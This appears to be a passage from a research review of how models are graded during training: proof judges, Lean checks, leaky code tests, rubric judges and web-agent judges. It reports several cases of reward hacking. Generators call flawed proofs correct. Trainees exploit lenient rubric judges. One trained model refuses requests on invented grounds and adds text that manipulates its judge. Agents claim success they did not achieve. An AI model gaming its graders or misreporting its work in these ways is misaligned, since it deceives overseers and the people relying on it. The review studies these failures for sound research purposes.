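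A bigger limitation is that a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was valid. Two errors can cancel out, or a model can guess a pattern from small cases without showing that it always holds. This may not matter if the developer wants only the final answer, but it matters a lot if the task is to prove a theorem, because the conclusion is known from the start and the model has to supply the reasoning.

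### Written proofs

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek found that models trained on final answers often declare a proof valid even when it contains obvious logical flaws. They therefore trained a judge before training the proof-writing model, which they call the generator.

They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with small errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamental flaw. The judge had to list the flaws it found in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. If the mathematicians gave a score of *s* and the judge predicted *s*′, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

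With this reward, the judge could get full marks on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing flaws. DeepSeek therefore added a second judge, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. DeepSeek trained the second judge on a set of the first judge's analyses that mathematicians had rated. It then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, so an accurate score with invented reasons no longer got full marks. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before.

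The generator then trained on the judge's scores with GRPO. DeepSeek noticed that it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws in them. To discourage this, the generator also had to write an assessment of each proof, and its total reward was

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

The first term is the judge's score for the proof. The second is high if the generator predicted that score accurately and described the flaws correctly. A generator that submits a fundamentally flawed proof, admits this and lists the flaws accurately earns 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is perfect, it earns nothing. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore gets some reward for being honest about a failed proof, but much more for fixing it.

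As the generator improves, its remaining mistakes become harder for the judge to find. To keep up, DeepSeek had the judge read each new proof many times and had the second judge confirm any flaws it reported. If enough readings agreed on a confirmed flaw, the proof got the corresponding low score. If no reading found a real flaw, it got a 1. These automatic labels became training data for the next version of the judge and entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds.

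The procedure relies on the same asymmetry as Leike's example of confirming a reported bug. Repeated reading also helps when a judge notices a flaw only some of the time. If it notices the flaw in one reading out of five, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 independent readings will catch it. But if the judge never notices that kind of flaw, the proof gets a perfect score, and the next judge is trained on that wrong score. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests that consistently missed flaws were not a serious problem at this stage.

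The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the judge that trained the model. The model used a lot of computing power to get these scores. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The problems it fully solved were those where a proof passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

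DeepSeek also reported that the model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. This is weaker evidence, because the scores came from DeepSeek's own judge, and the other two models had not been trained to satisfy it.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is strong evidence that a judge can replace an exact check in a difficult subject. It doesn't show that a weaker judge can, because the generator started as a copy of the judge, with the same underlying ability. Human experts also supplied the first labels. The judge's advantage came from using more computation on each proof. DeepSeek-V4 also pairs a generator with a judge of equal ability.

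### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean is about as close to a perfect grader as mathematics offers, because no one has to trust a reader's judgment of the proof. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks whether each step follows from the rules. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, however convincing it sounds.

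The remaining risk is mistranslating the original problem into a formal statement. Suppose the problem is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the translator forgets to require that the two numbers be prime. The formal statement is then trivially true, since 1 and *n* − 1 always add up to *n*. Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of that statement, but the proof does not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

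Mistakes can also be harder to notice. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 unless the author specifies that the numbers may be negative. This can make a statement that is true on paper false in Lean, and no trainee could then prove it.

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that lists 4,833 findings. The auditors proved 398 of them mechanically. Some of the formal statements were vacuous, which makes a model look better than it is, and others were impossible to prove. In training, a vacuous statement would give unearned rewards, and an impossible one would never produce a reward. Vacuous statements are more harmful than impossible ones if they are common enough for the trainee to learn to look for them.

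OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) shows how much checking can remain after a model writes proofs. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians have to read those arguments. If each manuscript took 12 hours, Leike's figure for reviewing a machine-learning paper, reading all 722 would take almost 8,700 hours.

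The manuscripts with Lean proofs need a different and usually much shorter check. A mathematician can skip the proof and check that the formal theorem and any definitions it depends on match what the manuscript claims. This still requires someone who understands both the formal statement and the manuscript. Neither check settles whether a theorem is new or interesting, since Lean accepts any valid proof.

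### Tests for code

A test suite can pass a wrong program or reject a correct one. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the only test checks that the inputs 3 and 5 give 5. A function that always returns its second input passes. Suppose another task is to find all pairs in a list that add up to 10, and the test requires a particular order that isn't in the task description. A correct program that lists the pairs in a different order fails.

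The first problem is common in older benchmarks. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Of the programs an untrained model wrote that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. Gupta and Joshi report that using eighty times as many tests for HumanEval, another set of short exercises, reduced models' measured success rates by up to 29%.

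Larger tasks don't necessarily have better tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent passes if its code changes satisfy the project's tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an attacker looked for wrong changes that would pass. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. It also succeeded on at least a quarter of the tasks it tried in R2E-Gym, a collection that developers use for training. These figures measure how often such changes can be found by looking for them, which ordinary agents don't usually do. But training can have the same effect as a deliberate search, because it reinforces any change that passes.

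OpenAI found the opposite error in the same benchmark. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Most of the flawed tests required specific implementation details, and many others required features that the task description didn't mention. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests required a function name that the description didn't give, so an agent could solve the stated problem and still fail because it chose another name.

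The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had selected for being hard to pass. Even if every other problem were sound, 82 of the 500, or about 16%, would have flawed tests. OpenAI also found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This matters especially for over-specific tests, because a model that has memorized the original solution can use the function name the tests require. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In another 2026 audit, it judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, to be broken.

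A test that requires a function name the task doesn't state will fail good and bad solutions alike, unless some attempt happens to guess the name. If one does, training reinforces the guess along with the rest of that attempt. The agent would then learn from these tasks to predict how a particular project names its functions, which is of little use to anyone who wants the stated problem solved.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

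Even a good test suite checks only behaviour, while a project's maintainers also care whether they can read the code and change it later. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared the two standards twice.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers examined its work and found none of it ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that code that passed every test still needed 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

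The second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would accept each one. Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of those. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

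After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were badly written.

METR cautions that the agents could not revise their work, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better. But code can pass tests without being acceptable to maintainers, however new the model that wrote it. An agent rewarded only for passing tests gets no extra reward for writing code that people can maintain.

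### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that training a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with tests that accept wrong programs barely taught it to write wrong programs, though it seems that it should.

Zhang trained two versions of the model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, for 400 steps each. One version earned reward for passing the original tests, the other for passing the roughly 100 extra tests per task in MBPP+. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang then evaluated both on 292 new tasks with extended tests.

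During training, the version with the weaker tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On the new tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower than the other version. The upper 95% confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set before the experiment as the largest difference that would still count as harmless. The extra reward therefore made training look more successful than it was, but had little measurable effect on the model's ability.

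The extended tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were definitely wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, for example because an extra test was defective or used inputs that the task didn't allow. Among programs from two other small models, made by different developers, the share was 45% and 63%.

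Some of the training signal did favour bad code. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones, so all of the positive advantage went to suspect programs. But the share of suspect programs among the rewarded ones didn't grow over 400 steps, or when Zhang extended training to 800. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes on the same tasks. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model was not converging on a trick.

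The likely explanation is that the errors were tied to individual tasks, so the model had no trick that would make every program pass. Zhang also predicted fairly accurately which tasks would later reward bad code (a rank correlation of 0.80) by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them.

Training improved both versions by only 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks and less than 2 on HumanEval. This makes the result less reassuring, because a difference of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of such a small gain. Zhang also found a hint of harm on the 47 new tasks whose original tests were leaky. The version trained on the weaker tests did 1.6 points worse on those tasks, but most of this gap came from five of them, and the other two models didn't clearly show the same pattern. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and short training.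 A stronger model with more training might find weaknesses that several test suites share.

### When a model has to write the check

Most of the successes in mathematics and code depend on exact, easy-to-run checks that people prepared in advance. If a weaker model had to prepare these checks, the results would again depend on its ability.

Current models have difficulty writing sound tests. In the study of wrong solutions to SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also had a language model write new tests to close the gaps. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the project's own solution. The new tests replaced false positives with false negatives. That may be an improvement for training, but a suite that rejects the known correct solution can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

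A more successful method combines a model's guesses with Lean and needs no answer key. The trainee answers a question several times, and a formal proof must confirm its most common answer. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained this way did about as well as models trained with correct answers. One averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% for the version trained with the key. The translation into Lean remains a weak point, and only 84.5% of the answers that the system confirmed were right. The method also needs a model that can prove an answer formally, which is often harder than finding the answer.

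## Open-ended answers scored by judges and rubrics

A parent who writes "My baby has a fever" needs good advice, but developers can't check a model's advice with an answer key or test suite. To train models on requests like this, they usually have a judge score the answers against a rubric. This scoring requires understanding the answers, so these tasks test the argument for weaker graders more directly than mathematics or code does.

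### From a rubric to a reward

In this kind of training, each prompt has its own rubric. For every criterion *j*, with weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, the judge decides whether the answer meets it (*b<sub>j</sub>* = 1) or not (*b<sub>j</sub>* = 0). The reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,b_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}$$

Positive weights reward things the answer should do, and negative weights penalize things it should avoid. Suppose two answers to the parent get these verdicts:

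| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when a baby with a fever needs urgent care | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks how old the baby is | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests giving fluids | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for babies | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

GRPO gives both answers the same advantage, although a parent with a very sick baby would be much better off with Answer A. If Answer B also recommended aspirin, its reward would fall to 0.1.

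Like a test suite, a rubric moves some of the grading work to before training. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but developers often have a model write rubrics. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which Google's Gemma 4 31B writes each rubric with the help of reference answers from other models, then applies it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 35.9 when the rubric writer had reference answers, compared with 32.0 without them.

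The reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge may misapply a criterion, for example by crediting Answer B with advice on urgent care because it mentions a doctor somewhere. A better judge can fix that kind of error, but not the other kind, where the rubric omits something that matters. The rubric above, for example, doesn't penalize an answer for being ten pages long or for making a false claim about thermometers.

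### Judges that misapply the criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a trainee gains from its judge's mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Their gold judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics.

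On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors in science were too generous. There, 19.8% of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and 4.4% rejected a criterion that the panel credited.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three gold judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was wrong according to the panel. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Medical trainees with 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini at about the same rate as the small one.

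The damage also showed up on HealthBench. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, even though GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A model in training can probably exploit all three by touching vaguely on as many topics as possible.

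However, trainees don't exploit every bias in a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Trainees found six of them after 68 to 478 steps, but never found the other two.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign for developers whose best judge is weak and who have no panel to consult. They gave the rubric to the model being trained, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. As long as training teaches the model to do what the rubric asks, the answers' probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. This measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them in all four runs. It can show when to stop training, but it doesn't correct the grades.

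### Can a cheap judge be good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a larger comparison of judges. All four authors are affiliated with Handshake AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in this kind of training.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the largest of the three also on legal and financial questions from a benchmark called PRBench. They screened 52 models as judges and selected 12 for training. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as gold judges, both for measuring how accurate each judge was and for scoring the trained models. The table shows some of the results on the hard part of HealthBench, where the highest possible score is 1:

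| Judge | Agreement with gold judges | 8B trainee | 4B trainee | 1.7B trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A judge's agreement with the gold judges did not reliably predict which judge would train the best model. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them far more often than Qwen3 Next 80B did, but the 8B trainee did about equally well with either. On the legal questions, models trained with seven judges of very different accuracy scored within a few points of one another. Agreement did help identify the worst judge, LFM2 24B.

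The most striking failure as a judge was Qwen3 8B. When it graded its own attempts, its score fell to half of what it had been before training. It also made both smaller trainees worse, so self-grading can't be the whole explanation. Its agreement figures imply a Youden's index of about 0.55, close to the 0.58 for Gemma 4 26B, one of the best judges. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the collapse and did not test for exploitable errors.

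Grading 1,000 tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all three subjects, the 8B trainee scored only one point lower with Gemma 4 26B than with the best judge for each test. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing these results, and they never trained a model with a gold judge, so nobody knows how much better the trainee would have done with an expensive judge. Cheap judges improved small trainees less. On a mix of easier and harder HealthBench questions, only three of eleven judges improved the 1.7B model.

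The study shows that a cheap judge can be good enough, but it doesn't show that a judge weaker than the trainee can be. Every judge whose size is public had at least as many parameters as the model it graded, and most had many more. Parameter count is a crude measure of ability, but benchmark scores support much the same conclusion. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the judge Gemma 4 26B scores 1,013 and the trainee Qwen3 8B scores 499. LFM2 24B, at 239, was the only judge in the study that scored lower than the trainee.

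The 8B model did improve with LFM2 24B as its judge, from 0.16 to 0.21 on the hard questions and from 0.33 to 0.34 on the mixed ones. This is the closest the study comes to a weaker grader improving a stronger trainee. But LFM2 24B's verdicts were barely more accurate than chance, and some models improve even with random rewards, so the trainee may have learned little about medicine from its grades. With the same judge, the 1.7B model's answers shrank to about one token.

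The choice of judge mattered more in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared five judges on medical and science questions. The trained models' scores varied substantially when only the judge changed. These results are compatible with Plesner's, because a cheap judge can be accurate and an expensive one doesn't always produce the best trained model.

In Plesner's study, average answers to the legal and financial questions also grew during training, from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. The extra length may be useful detail or padding. The gold judges' scores can't show which, because those judges used the same rubrics as the training judges, so they could catch criteria the training judges had misapplied but not criteria missing from the rubrics.

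### Criteria that leave out what matters

To look for criteria missing from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of gold judges compare answers from before and after training, both with the rubric and without it, for the medical model trained with the more accurate judge. The gold judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

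After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7. But they scored 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what a good answer should mention, but it is nearly impossible to list every way an answer could mislead someone. After training, answers met 43% of the "contains" criteria, up from 28%, and slightly fewer of the others. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they ran each setting only once.

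A more accurate judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in both subjects. Incomplete rubrics don't always ruin training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which leaving out criteria lowered performance gradually, while reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to scoring answers with a weighted sum. An answer can then make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting points for easy extras, as Answer B does in the example. To test this incentive before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

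They then trained Qwen3-4B with the same criteria but combined the verdicts in different ways. They measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that weren't used in training). One appropriateness criterion, for instance, is whether the answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

| How the reward was calculated | Coverage | Appropriateness |
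|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the answer meets the whole group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by about five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters but failed both of the physicians' criteria. Limiting the length barely helped. Changing how the verdicts were combined recovered only about a third of the loss, and every trained version in the table still scored much lower on appropriateness than the untrained model.

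A single overall score worked as well as the most elaborate grouping of criteria. This is a problem for the idea that rubrics help weak judges by splitting a hard verdict into easy ones, because adding up the easy verdicts lets the model being trained make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several trivial ones. A judge that gives one overall score can weigh the criteria against each other, but it also has to understand more.

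The reversal doesn't always happen. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges from different model families rescored answers without the rubric, and both rated the rubric-trained models slightly higher. In one comparison the average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755, a gain small enough that it could disappear with a different pair of judges.

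### When the trainee fools the gold judge

All of this evidence relies on stronger models to decide which answers are good. The design goes back to 2022 work on reward-model overoptimisation by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, which used one reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for the truth. The gold model supplied the data for training other reward models, then scored the language models optimised against them. The scores from the reward model used in training kept rising, while the gold model's scores eventually fell. Researchers have since treated a falling gold score as the typical sign of reward hacking.

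Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with current judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and found a case where the sign was missing. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. Some of these judges scored answers immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

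When the judges didn't reason, most trainees eventually got the highest possible score from their judge, while their scores from the gold judge showed the familiar rise and then fall. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

With judges that reasoned, the gold scores kept rising too. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, reached a very high score from the 120-billion-parameter gold judge. It was also tested on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. There it beat the reference model in about 90% of comparisons, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. During training, improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sped up sharply.

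Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers. In every one, the model used a trick it had learned: it refused the request on invented grounds and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as excellent. They had already included a warning against manipulative answers in the gold judge's instructions, and rewriting the instructions to target this trick didn't stop it from working.

A formula from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to explain how this can happen. It splits a judge's score into the true quality of the answer *q*, a bias *B* towards certain features, and random noise *ε*. Applied to both judges, this gives

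$$S_{\text{train}}=q+B_{\text{train}}+\varepsilon_{\text{train}},\qquad S_{\text{gold}}=q+B_{\text{gold}}+\varepsilon_{\text{gold}}$$

In reward hacking, training increases the bias term instead of quality. The gold judge exposes this only if it doesn't share the bias. Suppose the quality of a model's answers falls from 5 to 1 while both judges' biases rise from 0 to 7. Both scores then rise from 5 to 8, so the experiment looks like a success.

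In Liu's experiment, the judges that reasoned had learned to imitate the gold judge's thinking, so they probably picked up its weaknesses too. When judges had learned to reason without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, their trainees followed the ordinary pattern and ended with falling gold scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 4-billion-parameter version of these judges had scored 85.1, almost as high as the 85.9 of the version that had seen the reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics from the gold judge and did not reason scored 89.7, and its trainees still ended with falling gold scores.

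This makes a rising gold score weaker evidence than a falling one. If the gold score falls while the training judge's score rises, the two judges disagree, and at least one is rewarding something other than quality. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or the trainee may have found a weakness that both judges share. Mahmoud's finding that weak judges get exploited is therefore better supported than Plesner's finding that cheap judges do nearly as well as the best ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the two scores and acknowledges that its gold judge is not ground truth. In Liu's runs both scores ended very high, so this measure would have shown little hacking.

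Using several gold judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The trick that fooled GPT-OSS-120B also worked on GPT-4.1, but they may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much independent information as two. Human checks are safer but usually cover few verdicts. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, and neither found an error. Even if those 50 were a random sample, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

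The judge in Liu's experiment had half as many parameters as the agent it trained, but it wasn't clearly weaker, because it came from a newer family of models and had learned from the reasoning of a 120-billion-parameter model. When a Qwen3 judge reasoned but hadn't learned from the larger model, the agent improved very little. Liu's agent learned to get high scores from judges much more capable than itself, but it didn't become better at answering requests.

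### How much of the gap survives

Math problems have right answers, but competent judges disagree about what makes a good response to an open-ended request, which limits how accurately anyone can measure a grader. Plesner's three gold judges all agreed on only 81.5% of HealthBench criteria, and each pair agreed on 84% to 91%. Gemma 4 31B agreed with them on about 86%, so on criteria like these, a cheap judge already agrees with the gold judges about as often as they agree with one another.

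This supports the argument where the criteria are narrow. Checking whether an answer tells the parent to call an ambulance takes much less medical knowledge than deciding whether the parent should. The judge has less of an advantage on other criteria. Checking a claim about drug doses requires knowing the right dose, which is most of what the judge would need to write the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would score 50%.

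Overall quality is harder still. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, and had two strong judges compare answers from before and after training with the weighted sum. The judges saw no rubric and didn't know which model had written which answer. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
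|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, training was an almost complete success according to one judge and an almost complete failure according to the other. Using either one alone as the gold judge would have given a clear result. When judges disagree this much, we can't tell whether a weaker grader's rewards improved the trainee without first deciding which judge to use as the standard.

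The results are most encouraging for writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Rubric rewards seem to have improved some quality that two strong models can detect without the rubric. But the researchers couldn't explain why writing improved when medicine got worse, and both judges are language models, which may share preferences that human readers don't have.

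## Long agent tasks

An agent that designs a logo or updates a project board may take more than a hundred steps. Its grader has to decide from the record of those steps whether the agent did what the user asked, which is hard for several reasons.

The evidence that settles whether an agent succeeded can be anywhere in the record. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows a 115-step trajectory in two graphics programs. The task is to make a logo with a triangular accent, but partway through, the agent makes a pentagon instead. The remaining steps recolour and export the logo as requested, so the end of the record looks like a success.

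An agent can also do everything the user asked and then do something the user didn't ask for. In another trajectory from the same collection, the agent completed the requested project update but posted the message announcing it in a channel that the whole staff can read. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, accepted this trajectory. A rubric written in advance can't list every unrequested action that might cause harm.

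Many tasks have more than one acceptable result. A spreadsheet can be right with its rows in a different order, and a logo doesn't have to match a reference image pixel for pixel. A checker that requires the result to match a single reference file will reject some good work.

Finally, some results appear late or never. If an agent picks a supplier, the user may need a year to learn whether that supplier is reliable, and will probably never learn how the rejected suppliers would have performed.

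People also take a long time to grade trajectories. The contractor that made the AgentHorizon recordings reported spending about 4 hours per trajectory on inventing and recording the task and another 3.15 hours on reviewing it, although the recordings average only about 12 minutes. The reviewers still had unresolved doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings, all made by people who were trying to follow the instruction.

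### Judging web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models. The agents worked on web tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating company records. Six experts labelled the trajectories as successes or failures. On a sample that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

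The researchers then tested 12 judges, focusing on precision, the share of accepted trajectories that are successes. GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, when given the agent's reasoning and actions and a text outline of the final web page. The researchers concluded that judges this unreliable were of limited use for training, because about three in ten accepted examples would teach the agent to fail.

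Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, though, so it is fairer to measure how much the judge improves on accepting every attempt. The table compares the agents' average success rates, according to the experts, with the precision of two judges. The weaker judge is a reimplementation of the one from NNetNav, an earlier system that trained web agents.

| Set of tasks | Successes among all attempts | Successes among those GPT-4o accepted | Successes among those the NNetNav judge accepted |
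|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | about 38% | 70% | 54% |
| VisualWebArena | about 29% | 63% | 55% |
| WorkArena++ | about 15% | 63% | 43% |

By this measure, both judges had a large generation-verification gap of 16 to 48 percentage points. The judges and agents came from the same generation of models, and were sometimes the same model. So judges could usefully filter the work of agents about as capable as themselves, at least in early 2025, when the agents failed most of the time.

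The judges' mistakes suggest that this advantage may not last as agents improve. Judges often believed what the agent wrote about its own work. In one trajectory, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the trajectory. In another, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. An agent that learns to describe its work as complete could exploit this weakness on almost any task.

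The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers made the opposite mistake. Their precision was 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the real successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker rejected an agent's correct answer because it was a full sentence and the answer key contained only the park's name.

### Trajectories that almost follow the instruction

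AgentHorizon, published in October 2026, tests whether judges notice small departures from an instruction. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Each recording counts as a correct attempt at its own instruction and a wrong attempt at the other. The wrong attempts look competent because a person did complete a very similar task. After review, the collection had 523 correct and 850 wrong attempts, with a median length of 121 steps.

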